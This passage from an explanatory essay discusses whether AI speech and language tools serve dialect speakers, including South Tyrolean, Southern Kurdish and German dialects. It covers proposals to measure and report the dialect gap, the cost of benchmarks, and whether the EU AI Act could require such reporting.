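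In a 2022 paper, Bird also distinguished standardised languages, local languages and the contact languages that people use with outsiders, and argued that they serve different purposes. He rejected the idea that all languages sit on a single scale from under-resourced to well-resourced and should be moved up it by applying existing solutions. On this view, a chatbot in a language that people use only with their neighbours may not meet any need. Developers can learn what speakers want by asking them first. Hawaiian Pidgin speakers, for example, wanted satellite navigation to pronounce their street names.

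Both sides can cite the South Tyrolean speech model as evidence. It met a local demand and makes far fewer errors on the dialect than OpenAI's Whisper, the global product it was built from. But the project's few hours of recordings would have been nearly useless if OpenAI had not already trained Whisper on an enormous amount of speech. The companies' best argument is therefore that speaker-centred work depends on scale, which is hard to dispute. Their critics can best respond that OpenAI had no reason to build the South Tyrolean version and did not build it.

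Developers working at scale are also tempted to treat one variety as a stand-in for another. Platzgummer and colleagues worry that a company could claim to support Southern Kurdish by adapting its Central Kurdish tools. They predict, but have not shown, that some speakers would then move towards Central Kurdish online, while others would abandon Kurdish there for Persian or Arabic. A company that counts supported languages would not notice this harm, because its count would have gone up.

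Market incentives are also weaker for dialects than for languages. A Bhojpuri speaker who reads little Hindi or English may be a new customer, while someone in Leipzig who speaks Upper Saxon already uses the German version. The Geordie voice is a counterexample, since Google presumably already had plenty of users in Newcastle. Perhaps a new voice is worth building because people can hear it in an advertisement, unlike a lower error rate.

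Developers who want to put speakers first still have to decide which speakers to consult. Platzgummer and colleagues warn that community review can turn into language policing, with one faction deciding what counts as authentic. The German survey gives reason to take this warning seriously, because people active in preserving their dialect wanted spellcheckers noticeably more than other speakers did, and activists are the people who come to meetings. A developer who consulted only a dialect society could build something that most speakers of the dialect dislike.

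Governments could build tools too. OpenEuroLLM, a European project to train public language models, concentrates on the EU's official languages, so it does little for dialects. Platzgummer and colleagues would like public supercomputers to be used for dialects, but note that many speakers distrust the state for good reason. Turkey, for example, banned the public use of Kurdish until 1991.

In September 2026 some of the opposing parties joined the same coalition. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists 60 signatories, including AI companies, governments and community organisations, that aim to help that many people use AI "in their own language and voice" within five years. Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation are taking part, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative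 language data sets for AI* (2026). As at Howard, whether this is partnership or better-organised extraction will depend on who owns the recordings.

More recordings won't be enough for many languages. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* argues that more basic digital foundations have to come before training data, since over 6,000 of the world's 7,000 or so languages lack support across mainstream devices, operating systems and browsers. This partly supports the companies' case, because communities can record their own speech but can't add a keyboard to everyone's phone.

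### Making developers report the gap

Platzgummer and colleagues propose that developers should measure and report the dialect gap in their tools, and that governments should require or reward this. They reason that developers build what gets measured. The proposal is modest because it would not oblige anyone to improve anything, and the figures Google published for its new recogniser show why it is attractive. Whether it did any good would depend on the details.

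They define the gap as the loss of performance in dialects compared with English. For some varieties this is the right baseline, and for others it is misleading, as these invented scores show:

| | English | Local standard | Dialect | Gap against standard | Gap against English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss German | 90 | 88 | 66 | 25% | 27% |
| Southern Kurdish | 90 | 50 | 45 | 10% | 50% |

Southern Kurdish looks better served than Swiss German when each is compared with its local standard (Central Kurdish, for Southern Kurdish), but much worse served when both are compared with English. A rule would therefore have to require the raw scores for the dialect, the local standard and English. Those scores would also reveal whether a company had narrowed its gap by getting worse at the standard, as happened with one of the small models that researchers trained on varieties of English.

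Choosing the varieties is harder. A rule could cover every dialect with more than, say, a million speakers, but the text for testing them may not exist. Platzgummer and colleagues looked up German dialects in OPUS, a large public store of translated text:

| Dialect | Speakers | Words in its largest OPUS collection |
|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 15,000,000 | 156,237 |
| Alemannic | 7,162,000 | 3,030 |
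| East Franconian | 4,900,000 | 0 |
| Upper Saxon | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| Swabian | 820,000 | 203 |
| Kölsch | 250,000 | 6,940 |

The speaker numbers are rough figures from Wikipedia, but the dialect of Cologne has more text than East Franconian, which has about twenty times as many speakers. Even DIALECTBENCH, which covers 281 varieties, includes Bavarian but not South Tyrolean, and only two of the five major Kurdish varieties. A rule based on existing tests would mostly cover the dialects that researchers had already taken an interest in.

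New tests would not cost a large company much. MMLU-ProX, an exam-style test in 29 languages with expert checking, cost nearly $80,000 to develop, or about $2,800 per language. At that rate, tests for 281 varieties would cost less than $800,000. Dialects without a settled spelling would cost more, but the bigger problem is that a translated exam is the wrong test for them. Platzgummer and colleagues cite evidence that scores on translated tests agree well with human judgments in science and mathematics (correlations of 0.70 to 0.85) but poorly in question answering (0.11 to 0.30). They would prefer tests of speech and informal writing, along with a measure of whether a system's output is dialect or the standard language with a few local words added.

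Someone other than the developer would have to run the tests, or at least keep the questions secret, because models can learn published ones. Platzgummer and colleagues suggest that community organisations act as auditors, and national language institutes or universities could hold the recordings. Auditors would need native speakers to check the output and funding that didn't depend on the companies' goodwill.

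A reporting rule could also backfire. If it applied only to varieties that a company claimed to support, the easiest way to comply would be to stop making the claim. Google could drop the line about handling "diverse dialects" and change nothing else. The rule would therefore have to list the varieties it covers, so a government would decide which dialects count, and governments have a poor record of making that decision.

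### Whether European law already requires it

Platzgummer and colleagues think the EU's AI Act already offers "a legal hook" because it requires high-risk systems to be transparent and non-discriminatory. A system in public administration that fails to understand citizens who use a non-standard variety may therefore violate their fundamental rights.

The text of the Act supports some of this. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to use sufficiently representative data and look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 13 requires them to tell the organisations that use these systems, where appropriate, how well the systems perform for particular groups of people, which is fairly close to requiring them to report a dialect gap.

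But the Act mostly defines high risk by what a system is for. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits, screening job applicants and sorting emergency calls, but not public administration as a whole. A council chatbot that tells people when to put their bins out is not on the list, even if it handles Bavarian badly. Emergency calls are the strongest case for using the Act to improve dialect support, because frightened people speak as they normally do and someone can die if a street name is misheard.

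A court would also have to accept that failing to understand a dialect is discrimination. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on grounds including language and membership of a national minority, but it doesn't mention dialect. A South Tyrolean could argue that she belongs to a German-speaking minority in Italy. The authority would answer that its system understands standard German, which she learned to write at school.

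The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. If that happens, dialect speakers could prepare an argument based on the Act in 2026 but could not yet use it.

### Whether speakers would use it

Platzgummer and colleagues themselves raise the doubt that all this effort could go into tools few people use. South Tyroleans generally consider their Standard German good enough, and people associate language technology with English and other standard languages, so they may simply use Standard German with it. The same paper gives a reason to think otherwise, at least for speech. South Tyroleans write Standard German in formal settings, but they speak it mostly at school and with tourists and find it somewhat foreign, so asking a question aloud in it at home would be less natural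 than typing one.

There is little usage data to settle this. In 2024, Google said that over 40% of people using Gemini in Indian languages relied on voice, which suggests that speech matters a great deal outside English. But the figure is not broken down by dialect, and many of these users may have been speaking standard Hindi.

The clearest use of a dialect tool so far is by institutions. Archives in South Tyrol are using the local speech model to transcribe recordings on a large scale, and its developers are considering news broadcasting and tourism next. Many of the people who benefit will be outsiders who can't follow the dialect and need the Standard German text. Surveys of dialect speakers don't include these outsiders, and Platzgummer and colleagues recommend asking them too.

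People who switch to the standard without complaint also differ in how endangered their own dialect or language is. Platzgummer and colleagues consider the danger to the South Tyroleans' dialect remote, since nearly everyone around them speaks it. Most Southern Kurdish speakers under 50 are equally able to switch to Persian or Arabic, but everything they do online in those languages reduces their use of Kurdish. Low use of a Southern Kurdish assistant might therefore mean that it had come too late, not that nobody had needed it.
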